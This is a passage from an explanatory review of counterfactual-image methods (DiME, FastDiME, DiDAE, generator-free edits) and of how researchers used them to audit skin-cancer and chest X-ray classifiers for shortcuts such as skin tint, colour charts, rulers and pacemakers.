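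4. Take the diffusion model's own estimate of the next, slightly cleaner image, μ(*x*_t), and correct it: μ_g(*x*_t) = μ(*x*_t) − Σ(*x*_t) · ∇.
5. Draw *x*_{t−1} at random from a normal distribution with mean μ_g(*x*_t) and variance Σ(*x*_t), then return to step 2 until no noise remains.

*L*_c is low when the classifier gives the desired decision. *L*_1 is the pixel difference from the reference image, and *L*_perc is a perceptual loss, which compares how another neural network represents the two images. The three λs set the relative weights of these losses. Each new image is the one the diffusion model would have produced without guidance, moved slightly in the direction that reduces the three losses. The variance Σ scales this shift, so the losses have more influence while the image is still noisy.

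The second step makes DiME slow. In their experiments on medical images, Weng and colleagues set τ to 160. The complete denoising runs inside the loop would then add up to 160 + 159 + … + 1 = 12,880 steps for a single image. Their own method, FastDiME, replaces each run with a one-step estimate of the clean image:

*x̄*_t = (*x*_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · *ε̄*) / √ᾱ_t

Here *ε̄* is the network's estimate of the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The estimated clean image approximates the average of all the clean images that *x*_t could lead to. It also gives a steadier gradient than DiME, which uses a different random sample at every step. FastDiME was about 20 times faster than DiME and produced images of similar quality.

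FastDiME also restricts where the image can change. At each step after a warm-up, it compares the estimated clean image with the reference image and builds a mask of the pixels that differ by more than a threshold. Outside the mask, it restores the original pixels with the amount of noise appropriate to that step. An earlier method, ACE, repainted the unmasked areas only after the edit was complete. The classifier did not guide this repainting, so the decision could flip back. FastDiME applies its mask during the guided process, so later steps can compensate for the restored pixels.

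This kind of mask works well for features that cover a small area, such as a pacemaker or a ruler. But like a region chosen in advance, it helps little when a tint covers the whole photograph.

Developers can train a diffusion model once for a type of image and use it with many classifiers, but DiME and FastDiME still need gradients from the guiding classifier at every step. A related method, DVCE, also needs a second version of the classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, and its explanations may not fully apply to the original. Another, Diff-SCM, shares part of its network with the classifier, so it works only with that classifier. Weng and colleagues mainly guide FastDiME with a separate network that detects a suspected shortcut, which produces a targeted edit rather than an explanation of the diagnosis.

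### Editing one component of a foundation model

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) make the edit without gradients. Their disentangled diffusion autoencoder, DiDAE, builds on a foundation model, a network trained on a large and varied collection of images to represent any image as a list of numbers, *z*. For tissue images, they use PLIP, a pathology foundation model.

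A "dictionary" splits this representation into components. Each component *k* has a direction *v*_k and a coefficient *c*_k, which states how strongly it is present in the image. If people have labelled features in some of the images, software can align components with those features. Otherwise it can use the directions in which representations vary most, or train a sparse autoencoder, which describes each image with a few components from a very large set. An edit changes one coefficient from *c*_k to *c*_k′:

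*z′* = *z* + (*c*_k′ − *c*_k) · *v*_k

A diffusion model then turns *z′* back into an image. It starts from a noise code computed from the original image. This code preserves features that the representation doesn't specify, such as pose, layout and texture.

To connect the components to a diagnosis, the software fits a linear formula, *P*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*, to the classifier's outputs. A step of −*P*(*z*) / (*w* · *v*_k) along component *k* then reaches the decision boundary. If darkness and tint were the components of the two-cue skin classifier, with its logit of 0.6 and weights of 2 and 3, the steps would be −0.3 for darkness and −0.2 for tint, the same as the single-cue changes found earlier. A search for one smallest change might return only the darker or lighter lesion. DiDAE produces a separate image for each component, so the auditor would also see the change in tint.

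An earlier version of the method in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) took a step twice as long as the distance to the decision boundary, so that *P* would favour the new decision as strongly as it had favoured the old one. If the classifier hardly uses a component, *w* · *v*_k is close to zero and this step becomes enormous. The later version sets the coefficient to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images, which keeps it within the range of real data.

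Because *P* is only an approximation, the real classifier must score the finished image. In a test on photographs of boats, changing one component flipped *P*'s decision for 309 images. Only four of those edits also flipped the real classifier's decision and demonstrably changed the intended component.

Bender and colleagues report that DiDAE is up to 2,000 times as fast as leading methods, but that figure is for simple synthetic squares. On the squares, DiDAE produced about 48 images a second, compared with 0.02 for SCE, the gradient-based method from the 2025 paper by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues. On the tissue images from two hospitals, DiDAE produced 0.35 images a second, which was 17 times as fast as SCE but slightly slower than FastDiME at 0.43.

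On those tissue images, 58% of DiDAE's attempts flipped the decision in a way that carried over to a separately trained copy of the classifier, compared with 50% for DiME, 43% for SCE and 35% for FastDiME. DiDAE's lead over DiME and SCE is uncertain because each had only one run and DiDAE's result varied by about ten percentage points between runs.

DiDAE can separate features that overlap in space, which masks cannot do. However, a component may not correspond to anything a person could name. Keeping texture in the noise code could also be a drawback for skin audits, because an edit to *z* might not show that a classifier relies on the texture of the surrounding skin.

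### Building the edit from the classifier's own evidence

Kelly and colleagues do not use a generator. They first collect images that the classifier labels as diseased and find the pixels responsible. A program called ReX divides each image into four parts, blanks out different combinations of them and checks which combinations preserve the decision. It then subdivides the important parts and repeats the process from many different starting divisions. This yields a small set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to label the image as diseased when the rest is blank. In a stricter version, blanking out those pixels must also change the decision.

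For a new image that the classifier labels healthy, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the most similar image in the diseased collection, using the straight-line distance between pixel values.
2. Look up the pixels responsible for its diagnosis and make a sorted list of their values.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position those pixels had in the diseased one.
4. Move each pixel inside the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier again.
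5. If the decision stays the same, take larger steps and then try a larger rectangle. Stop when the decision flips or when no combination works within the permitted distance.

An optional last step smooths the outline. The procedure needs only the classifier's decisions, and repeating it gives the same image every time. An auditor can also choose the location to test whether changing a particular structure is enough to flip the diagnosis.

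Kelly and colleagues tried the method on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 skin images, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. They compared it with a GAN and a diffusion method, and counted a success when the decision flipped and the image stayed within a set distance of the original. With tight limits on distance, their method did best. It succeeded for 85% of the brain slices and 67% of the skin images, though the limits for skin were slightly looser on one measure of distance and almost twice as loose on the other. When they allowed larger changes to the skin images, the GAN and the diffusion method succeeded more often.

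The list keeps the values of the diseased pixels but discards their arrangement, so the program can lighten, darken or recolour an area but cannot draw a hair or an irregular network of pigment. The method also needs a varied collection of diseased images to borrow from.

### Realistic, or only close?

The generator-free method follows the view that an audit image need only be close to the original and change the decision. Kelly and colleagues prefer this standard to realism partly because they worry that generators add extra changes.

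The software can make unintended changes to an image. The original version of Progressive Exaggeration altered a red dot that the classifier almost certainly ignored. The chest X-ray autoencoder lowered scores just by rebuilding the image. In experiments by Kelly and colleagues, the GAN made different patients' images look very similar, and the diffusion method sometimes produced a completely different lesion. Comparing such an image with the original would reveal so many differences that it would explain very little.

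Closeness and a changed decision are not enough either, because an ordinary adversarial attack would score extremely well on the measure that Kelly and colleagues use. Their method partly avoids this problem by borrowing values from real images and changing only a limited area, both mild requirements of realism. They have not yet tested whether clinicians can learn anything from the results.

DeGrave and colleagues studied realistic images because they wanted to know how classifiers might fail on the images that clinics and patients actually submit. They accepted that their audit would reveal little about unusual inputs. If adding a grey rectangle makes a classifier label a healthy brain scan a "tumour", developers should know about the weakness, but the result doesn't identify a group of patients it will affect. If adding a pink tint flips the decision, by contrast, the hospital can check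 which cameras produce such a tint.

A test on a copy of the classifier cannot replace a judgement about realism either, because two networks can evidently respond the same way to patterns that mean nothing to a person. Bender, Kunz and colleagues found that SCE sometimes added masks and strange textures to faces, yet 96.5% of its flips carried over to the copy.

Realism is therefore the better requirement for finding shortcuts, provided that the auditor also checks what the generator adds. As the methods above suggest, the auditor can compare the counterfactual with an unedited reconstruction, compare versions edited in opposite directions, or plant a mark that the classifier is known to ignore. The generator-free approach is most useful when there are too few images to train a generator, or when the auditor wants to know how small a change can flip the classifier's decision.

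### Cost, access and the cues each method can show

Reported speeds are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different hardware and images. The speeds for DiME, FastDiME and DiDAE come from the same tests on a single Nvidia A100 processor.

| Method | Needed from the classifier | What developers must train | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | Gradients throughout the generator's training | A generator for each classifier and image collection | One week to one month per generator |
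| Latent shift | A gradient for each image, plus scores | One autoencoder, reusable | One gradient and a series of decoded images per patient |
| StylEx | Gradients throughout the generator's training, scores for the search | A generator for each classifier | Search of 5 minutes or 12 hours, after training |
| DiME | Gradients at every denoising step | One diffusion model, reusable | 0.02–0.03 images a second |
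| FastDiME | Gradients at every denoising step | One diffusion model, reusable | 0.4–2.4 images a second |
| DiDAE | Scores | A decoder and dictionary for each type of image, plus a linear formula for each classifier | 0.35–48 images a second |
| Generator-free method | Decisions | Nothing | A search for the responsible pixels in each collected image, then repeated queries |

People outside the company that developed a classifier often have access only to its scores. They can use only DiDAE, if a suitable foundation model and decoder exist, or the generator-free method. A regulator or hospital that can obtain the classifier's parameters can choose from more methods. If it has many classifiers to examine, a reusable autoencoder or diffusion model avoids the weeks of training that Progressive Exaggeration requires for each one.

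Most of this work uses small images. The chest X-ray autoencoder and FastDiME's medical experiments used 224 × 224 pixels, and StylEx used 256 × 256. Many classifiers shrink their input to a similar size, so a generator that does the same loses no detail the classifier would have received. But the generated image can lack details the classifier uses if the classifier works at a higher resolution, or if the generator blurs details that survive the shrinking. Cohen and colleagues suspected that 224 pixels were too few to show the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, which would make a chest tube even more useful to the classifier. The generator-free method edits the classifier's input directly, so the rest of the image keeps all its detail.

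The methods also suit different cues. Progressive Exaggeration can change colour, texture and small structures anywhere in the image, which makes it useful for skin images. Latent shift works best for large shapes, such as the outline of the heart, and tends to lose fine detail. StylEx can add whole objects but may change several features at once. FastDiME's mask suits compact objects, while DiDAE can handle broad, overlapping features if the foundation model represents them. The generator-free method shows changes in brightness or colour within a patch.

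The generators cannot be expected to draw cues that are missing from their training images. If an auditor trains one on photographs without surgical ink, its counterfactuals will not show that the classifier responds to ink. Rare cues pose a similar problem. DeGrave and colleagues caution that their audit provides little information about features that seldom appeared in their images, such as patches.

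## What counterfactual images showed about five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues used their modified version of Progressive Exaggeration to audit five skin-cancer classifiers. Two dermatologists compared hundreds of pairs of altered images and recorded the differences within each pair. All five classifiers responded to the darkness of the lesion, as a dermatologist would, but also to features of the surrounding skin and the image's overall tint. The team released the audit as a preprint in May 2023 and later published it in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), revised the account and added experiments on colour and brightness.

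### The classifiers and the images

The team wanted a mix of academic models and products that the public could already use.

| Classifier | Origin | Intended images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a 2017 academic model known for "dermatologist-level" performance | Dermoscopic and clinical | Dermoscopic and clinical |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model, a later version of which has European approval | Clinical | Clinical |
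| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Clinical | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Clinical | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition | Dermoscopic | Dermoscopic |

The smaller competition model reached an AUC of 0.966 in cross-validation, compared with 0.985 for the original winner. Models with similar accuracy can use different cues, so the team did not present its results as an audit of the winner.

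The dermoscopic images came from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and the clinical images came from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection drawn from online dermatology atlases. The team kept only melanomas and benign growths that resemble them, such as moles, which left 20,260 dermoscopic and 889 clinical images. The ISIC diagnoses are more reliable, since pathologists had confirmed 13,072 of them under the microscope, but most of the patients have light skin. Fitzpatrick17k covers more skin tones, and its images are closer to the photos people take with their phones.

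Every classifier received both kinds of image, though all except DeepDerm were designed for only one.

The team first measured each classifier's AUC, including on a third collection, DDI. Its 282 clinical images come from Stanford clinics and became public only after the team had obtained the classifiers, so none of the developers could have trained on them. No classifier performed satisfactorily on DDI. The collection includes many patients with dark skin, as well as rare diseases and lesions that were probably hard to diagnose, since doctors had chosen to biopsy them. External tests like this one can reveal poor performance but not which image features caused it.

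### From pairs of images to a list of cues

For each reference image, a generator made two counterfactuals, with target scores of 0.05 and 0.95. The team kept a pair only if the classifier classified one image as benign and the other as malignant, and neither dermatologist rejected an image for visible artefacts.

A reference image stayed in the audit only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, so differences between classifiers could not come from differences between patients. Ninety-two clinical images passed, about a tenth of the 889 in the collection, and the team included 100 dermoscopic images to have a similar number. The rule favours images that every generator handled well, so the results could miss cues that matter mainly in the excluded images.

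The dermatologists, each with six years of experience, worked independently. They viewed the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which image the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed the attributes that differed and which image showed more of each.

For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in free text. The team then grouped similar phrases under preset terms. For example, "more skin lines" became part of "prominence of skin grooves". For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from these terms or add new ones. Starting with free text let them report cues that nobody had thought to list. The team discarded 4% of the images because at least one dermatologist could not assess them.

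The team then calculated how often the dermatologists noted each attribute. If a reading is one dermatologist's judgement of one pair, the score for classifier *c*, attribute *a* and direction *d* is

*s̄*(*c*, *a*, *d*) = readings that noted *a* in direction *d* / all readings

The direction is "malignant" or "benign", depending on which version showed more of the attribute. The team called a direction predominant only if its score was more than twice the opposite direction's score.

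Suppose two dermatologists each assess 100 pairs, giving 200 readings. One notes pinker skin in the malignant version 30 times and the other 20 times, so the malignant score is 50/200, or 25%. Together they note pinker skin in the benign version 12 times, so the benign score is 6%. Since 25 is more than twice 6, pinkness counts as a malignant cue for this classifier. If the benign score had been 15%, the team would have recorded that the direction varied by image.

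These scores measure how often a cue appeared, not how strongly it affected the classifier. A cue can score highly because it is relevant to many images, because the generator draws it easily or because people notice it easily. A faint change that greatly changes the classifier's output might get a low score. DeGrave reports that the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a cue was present and on its direction, but not on how often it appeared. The directions are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

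### Pigment in the lesion and cues around it

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both kinds of image. The dermatologists noted it in more than half of the pairs. It pointed towards malignancy in every case except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were not in that classifier's training data.

Other lesion cues also matched medical practice. The classifiers usually rated images with more colours as more malignant. For DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, malignant dermoscopic versions often had an atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of pigmented lines. For SIIM-ISIC, they often had a blue-white veil, a patch of blue pigment under a whitish haze. Dermatologists treat both as signs of melanoma.

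The team also tried three kinds of saliency map on SIIM-ISIC. The maps suggested only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and even that was inconsistent across the maps. The malignant counterfactuals of the same three lesions showed darker pigment, more colours, redness or a blue-white veil, which are features a dermatologist can discuss.

The classifiers differed more outside the lesion. This table lists every cue from the surrounding skin or the whole image that ranked among a classifier's ten most frequent differences, with the most frequent first.

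| Classifier | Dermoscopic images | Clinical images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Pink tint, fine blood vessels, brown spots, redness | Darker skin, hair, brown spots, redness |
| ModelDerm | Skin grooves, hair, pink tint | Redness, pink or red tint, darker skin |
| Scanoma | Skin grooves, pink tint, net-like pattern, fine blood vessels, brown spots | Redness, brown spots, darker skin, fine blood vessels |
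| SSCD | Blurriness, pink tint, brown spots | Darker skin, redness, brown spots, hair, pink or red tint |
| SIIM-ISIC | Pink tint, redness, hair, darker skin | Darker skin, darker image, redness, cooler colours, fine blood vessels |

The same cue could push different classifiers in opposite directions. Brown spots on the surrounding skin raised the malignancy scores of some classifiers and lowered those of others. Pinker skin lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's. Skin grooves, the fine lines that cross normal skin, pushed both Scanoma and ModelDerm towards benign. The effect of redness depended on the classifier and sometimes on the kind of image. If these cues carried stable information about melanoma, classifiers trained for nearly the same task would be more likely to respond to them in the same direction. The differences suggest that the classifiers learned at least some of these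 cues from the particular images in their training sets, although brown spots can reflect sun damage and may have some diagnostic value.

Hair usually shifted the classifiers' predictions towards benign in dermoscopic images but could shift them towards malignant in clinical ones. In *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggested that a training set might have contained many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. That could explain the clinical results, but the dermoscopic results would require the opposite coincidence, with hair appearing more often around benign lesions. The audit identifies what a classifier responds to, but finding out why would require examining the training data, which neither app's developer has described.

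A cue's absence from the table is weak evidence that a classifier does not use it. Besides missing rare features, the generators may be poor at making large changes in shape, so their images could have failed to reveal an effect of lesion size. The dermatologists also recorded each attribute separately, so the scores do not show whether one cue matters only in combination with another.

The dermatologists mostly agreed with the classifiers about which image in a pair looked more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm, whose agreement with them was worse than chance on dermoscopic images and also poor on clinical images. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most on both collections, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. Agreement with doctors on altered images therefore can't replace a test of accuracy.

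### A false alarm and the texture of the skin

Scanoma misclassified one benign lesion as malignant. From that image, the generator made a benign version and a malignant version. In the benign version, the lesion was noticeably lighter and the surrounding skin had more prominent grooves. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that the lesion's darkness and the lack of prominent grooves had both contributed to the error. A dermatologist might also worry about a dark lesion, but the team considered the texture of the surrounding skin probably irrelevant to the diagnosis.

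Because both features changed together, the pair does not show how much each contributed. The error also came from a dermoscopic image, whereas Scanoma is meant for ordinary photographs. Grooves were among the ten most frequent differences for Scanoma and ModelDerm only on dermoscopic images, which neither classifier was designed for. The audit is good evidence that the networks can respond to skin texture, but much weaker evidence that texture causes errors when people use Scanoma with a phone camera.

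The sources describe the cue differently. The preprint described this image as lacking prominent skin grooves or reticulation, a net-like pattern, while DeGrave mentions only reticulation. Both place the cue in the texture of the surrounding skin, but a developer who wanted to test it would have to decide exactly what to draw.

Some errors did not involve the background. Scanoma also wrongly flagged a benign lesion with dark pigment and an atypical pigment network, but the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it too. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the counterfactual version it classified as malignant had lighter pigment, more redness, less hair and more colours. Only the additional colours would clearly make a dermatologist more suspicious.

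### Changing only the colour

The team could check one cue without a generator. No available software could reliably add an atypical pigment network while leaving everything else alone, but a formula can shift the colour of every pixel. The team applied one to all 20,260 dermoscopic images:

1. Convert the image to CIELUV, a colour system with one coordinate for lightness, *L*\*, and two for colour, *u*\* and *v*\*.
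2. Replace (*u*\*, *v*\*) with (*u*\* + *a*, *v*\* + *b*), where *a*² + *b*² = 20², and leave *L*\* unchanged.
3. Convert the image back and run the classifier on it.
4. Average the change in score over all the images.
5. Repeat with other values of *a* and *b* to cover the full range of hues.

The team chose a shift strength of 20 by eye. The shift had to be visible but still look like something a camera might produce.

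The results went in the same direction as the counterfactual pairs. For example, a pink shift lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's. The largest average change across all hues and classifiers was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall of that size would change the classification of an image scored 0.6 from malignant to benign. DeGrave later repeated the experiment with two other colour formulas. The largest average changes ranged from 0.13 to 0.18 across the three formulas, and the conclusions stayed much the same.

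This is the strongest evidence in the audit, because it uses real images and does not depend on what a generator can produce. It also supports the interpretation that "pinker skin" was often a change in the whole picture. The formula resembles the white-balance correction in a digital camera, which compensates for the colour of the light. In *More than skin deep*, an article from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, the audit's lead author gives lighting and colour balance as possible causes of the pinkness. Two photographs of the same mole under different lamps could therefore receive different scores.

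The team also took the agreement as support for its other findings. But the experiment tested only colour, so it does not directly confirm the findings about hair, brown spots or skin grooves. An average can also hide effects on individual patients. If a tint raised half the scores by 0.2 and lowered the rest by 0.2, the average change would be zero.

### Skin tone or lighting

Darker background skin was the second most frequent difference in the clinical images, and it was consistently associated with predictions of malignancy. The effect was clearest in SIIM-ISIC, a classifier trained on ISIC images of mostly light-skinned patients.

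The darkening took several forms. In some pairs, it affected only the skin at the edge of the lesion, which in effect enlarged the lesion, or it deepened a shadow. In others, it spread evenly across the skin, and the team could not tell whether the change represented darker skin or dimmer light. Both affect how dark skin looks in the photographs used to train a generator, and the training does not require the generator to change one without the other.

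DeGrave and colleagues considered both explanations worrying. If a classifier responds to skin tone itself, it could give the same kind of lesion a higher score on darker skin. If it responds to lighting, dark-skinned patients could still be at a disadvantage, because camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin. Flash reflections, which also influenced some classifiers, could add to the problem.

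DeGrave tried to distinguish between the explanations by changing the brightness of the clinical images with three different formulas. Unlike in the colour experiments, the conclusions varied considerably with the formula. Even a consistent result would have been hard to interpret, because darkening a whole photograph also darkens the lesion, and nearly every classifier gave darker lesions higher scores.

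The audit therefore suggests how a classifier might treat patients unequally, but it does not establish that any of the five does so because of skin tone. It also does not fully explain the poor results on DDI. If a classifier scored lesions on dark skin as more likely to be malignant, it would raise more false alarms at a fixed threshold, but this would not by itself make it miss melanomas.

### Access and cost

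The team could not audit several prominent models because it lacked access to their parameters. It examined the 2018 version of ModelDerm because the developers had published that version's parameters but withheld those of the latest version because of their commercial plans. The findings may therefore not apply to the later version that European regulators approved.

The team could extract and convert the two apps' networks without the developers' help because the Android installation files contained the parameters. They could not have done this with an app that sends photographs to a company's server for analysis.

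The converted networks behaved almost exactly like the originals. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma's scores correlated at 0.99 with the original's, and the rebuilt SSCD's scores matched exactly. But the team changed how SSCD prepares its images. In the app, the user draws a box around the lesion and the software stretches the box into a square. The team instead cropped the centre of each image, as it did for the other classifiers. Scores from this version had a correlation of 0.92 with scores from a version that stretched the whole image. The audit therefore tested the network inside the app but did not cover how people frame their photographs.

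Other researchers can download the team's code and generators, but the team has no right to distribute the apps' parameters, so anyone repeating that part of the audit has to extract them again. Outside scrutiny is already needed. Stanford HAI reported in February 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any image-based AI model for dermatology, although app stores offered many of them. Daneshjou worried that consumers did not know what they were getting.

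Each generator takes a week to a month to train on a single graphics card, so training all ten in turn would take between ten weeks and ten months. The team retrained a generator for Scanoma to check whether the results depended on chance, and the main differences between benign and malignant versions reappeared.

The dermatologists' time was a smaller burden. The 192 reference images and five classifiers made 960 pairs to assess. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist needed roughly 24 hours, plus the time spent rejecting poor images beforehand. A company with access to its own classifier could do this analysis before releasing a product, but repeating it after every update would be harder because each new version of the classifier needs new generators.

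### Later work on skin classifiers

*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) describes a newer method, in which a diffusion model both classifies skin lesions and generates its own counterfactual images. To classify an image, the model reconstructs it under each possible diagnosis and picks the diagnosis that gives the smallest error. In one example, the model turns a melanoma into a healthy lesion by changing its colour and intensity. This fits the audit of the five classifiers, where pigment was important, but one example cannot show how often the model uses colour or whether it also relies on the background.

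In November 2026, a larger study by Rahman, Islam and colleagues, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, examined classifiers they had trained on public dermoscopic images. Their diffusion model takes seven numbers as input, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. The team raised one number from 0 to 1 in steps, kept the other inputs fixed and recorded how the classifier's logit changed. The images were entirely synthetic, so the team was making targeted edits rather than searching for the smallest change to a patient's photograph.

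Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on one ISIC collection by an average of 3.12, enough to lift a score of 0.20 to about 0.85. It also increased the logit in all six classifiers trained on a different collection, by an average of 4.01. Changing only the image's overall colour also changed the output, with darker images scoring higher. Rahman and colleagues note that this agrees with the earlier audit's findings on pigment and colour. But their pigmentation setting also altered other features, including the blue-white veil, so the classifiers were not responding to pigment alone.

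They also trained 18 networks on randomly shuffled diagnoses, a comparison that the earlier audit lacked, so the networks could not have learned what melanoma looks like. Of the four features that the team could vary most reliably, pigmentation still had the largest effect in 11 of the 18. After adjusting for how widely each network's outputs normally vary, the average effect in six of the real melanoma classifiers was about four times as large as in the networks trained on shuffled diagnoses.

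Darker pigment led every list, but this is weak evidence that the classifiers learned to use pigment for diagnosis. A neural network may respond to a darker patch simply because it is a large visual change, whatever labels it was trained on. The comparison with shuffled labels is more convincing because it measures how much the response exceeds that of a network trained on meaningless labels.

The 2026 study is less informative about shortcuts. All seven checklist features describe the lesion, and no dermatologist examined the altered images for other differences. The images were only 128 pixels square, so they could show little fine skin texture. The study could test how a classifier responds to pigment and colour, but it could not vary the hair, brown spots or skin grooves that the dermatologists had noticed in the earlier audit. Its classifiers were research models, so its results do not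 show whether newer commercial products respond to those cues.

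## Measuring reliance on a suspected shortcut by changing it alone

When auditors do not know what a classifier relies on, they can search for the smallest change that flips its decision. If they already suspect a particular cue, such as a ruler in a skin photograph, they can add or remove it, leave the rest of the image unchanged and compare the classifier's scores for the two versions. A difference in scores shows that the cue matters, even if the decision stays the same.

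Software can run this test on thousands of patients because nobody has to study pairs of images and name the differences. Weng and colleagues add that new images need no diagnoses, because the auditor compares the classifier's outputs with each other rather than with the correct answers. Both versions of an image show the same patient, so a difference in score cannot arise because one patient was sicker, as it can when auditors compare people with and without chest drains. However, auditors can only test cues they have thought of, and the result is misleading if the edit changes anything else the classifier uses.

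### Two measures and a null edit

Suppose an auditor edits *n* images. Let *f*(*x*_i) be the classifier's score for image *i* and *f*(*x*_i′) its score for the edited version. One measure of reliance is the share of decisions that change:

change rate = (number of images whose scores cross the threshold) / *n*

The other is the mean shift in score, which researchers calculate with or without its sign:

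signed shift = average of *f*(*x*_i′) − *f*(*x*_i)

absolute shift = average of |*f*(*x*_i′) − *f*(*x*_i)|

The change rate has a direct clinical meaning because each changed decision could be a missed cancer or a false alarm. But it also depends on how many images score close to the threshold. In the two-cue skin classifier, lowering the tint by 0.25 reduces one lesion's score from 0.65 to 0.46, which changes the decision, and the other's from 0.90 to 0.81, which does not. Across the two images, the change rate is 50% and the signed shift is −0.14, although the classifier relies on tint equally in both.

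Signed shifts can cancel out if an edit raises some scores and lowers others. Using absolute shifts prevents this, but it also counts every small disturbance, so the result is rarely zero even when the classifier ignores the cue.

Editing an image can itself disturb a classifier, so auditors need to compare the edit with a null edit, which alters the image in a similar way without changing the cue. If painting out a ruler changes 12% of decisions and painting over a random area of skin changes 10%, the ruler may account for very little of the 12%. Auditors who repaint part of an image can repaint a different part as the null edit, and those who use a generator can have it rebuild the image with every attribute unchanged.

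### Colour charts in skin images

Many photographs in the ISIC archive include a colour-calibration chart, an elliptical coloured patch near the edge. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found charts in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard neural network, VGG16, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. They classified an image as cancer when the network's score was above 0.4.

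The team removed charts from benign test images and added them to malignant ones. To remove a chart, it used inpainting, in which a second network fills a masked area with plausible pixels. This network had learned from skin images without charts, so it filled the gap with skin. The team enlarged the masks slightly because a leftover rim of colour could have led the network to repaint the chart. To add charts, it cut them out of benign images and pasted them into the malignant ones. It discarded images in which the chart overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492.

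As a null edit, the team inpainted random ellipses in test images that had no chart. Sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 87.0% and specificity rose from 53.7% to 55.9%, so inpainting itself pushed scores slightly towards benign. Removing a real chart had the opposite effect, raising the malignancy score in 99.7% of the benign images. The average shift was 0.268, and 21.1% of the decisions changed to malignant.

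Adding charts was more dangerous. The malignancy score fell in 98.9% of the malignant images, and sensitivity dropped from 88.6% to 19.1%. This means the classifier had caught 320 of the 361 cancers and missed 251 of those 320 (78%) once a chart was added.

The edits also show that comparing different patients can overstate the charts' effect. On unedited benign images, specificity was 99.9% with a chart and 53.7% without one, a gap of 46 percentage points. Removing the charts from the images that had them lowered specificity only to 78.8%, so the charts themselves accounted for about 21 points. Nauta and colleagues suggest that charts tended to appear beside more obviously benign lesions.

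They then tried to correct the classifier by inpainting the charts in the training images and retraining it. The table compares the two classifiers, using absolute shifts.

| Edit | Classifier | Mean shift in score | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart removed from benign images | Original | 0.268 | 21.1% |
| Chart removed from benign images | Retrained | 0.044 | 0.6% |
| Chart added to malignant images | Original | 0.462 | 69.5% |
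| Chart added to malignant images | Retrained | 0.206 | 33.5% |

On the full test set, the retrained classifier had a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 77.5%, compared with 90.2% and 75.0% for the original, so ordinary testing would hardly have distinguished the two.

After retraining, removing charts had almost no effect, but adding one still changed a third of the decisions. The retrained classifier cannot have learned that charts mean "benign", because its training images no longer contained any. Inpainting the same areas with skin did not cause the large drops in score, so the charts were not hiding important parts of the picture. Nauta and colleagues think the network may have responded unpredictably to charts because they were now unfamiliar.

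Some of the changes behind the original classifier's 69.5% figure could therefore reflect a general response to a bright, coloured object rather than the learned link with benign lesions. The gap between 69.5% and 33.5% gives only a rough estimate of what the learned link added, because the original classifier had processed thousands of charts in training and so was already familiar with them. Pasting in a neutral object of the same size would have been a better null edit.

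Null edits can also accidentally alter other shortcuts. In a few images, the random ellipse covered ruler markings, and the malignancy score dropped. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in this archive, so the classifier may have relied on them too.

### Pacemakers, chest drains and rulers

A coloured ellipse is easy to cut out and paste, but a pacemaker in a chest X-ray is harder because its wires cross the heart and lungs. Weng and colleagues made such edits with FastDiME, guided by a detector of the suspected cue. The diagnostic classifier is not used in the edit.

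To find out whether the resulting shifts measure reliance, they trained classifiers with controlled exposure to the shortcut. For each of three diagnoses, they built training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained the shortcut. The 50% set was balanced, so the shortcut carried no information about the disease. They tested every classifier on balanced images, then removed the shortcut from images that had it and added it to those that did not.

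| Diagnosis and cue | Diseased training images with the cue | Absolute shift | Signed shift, cue removed | Signed shift, cue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
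| Malignant lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

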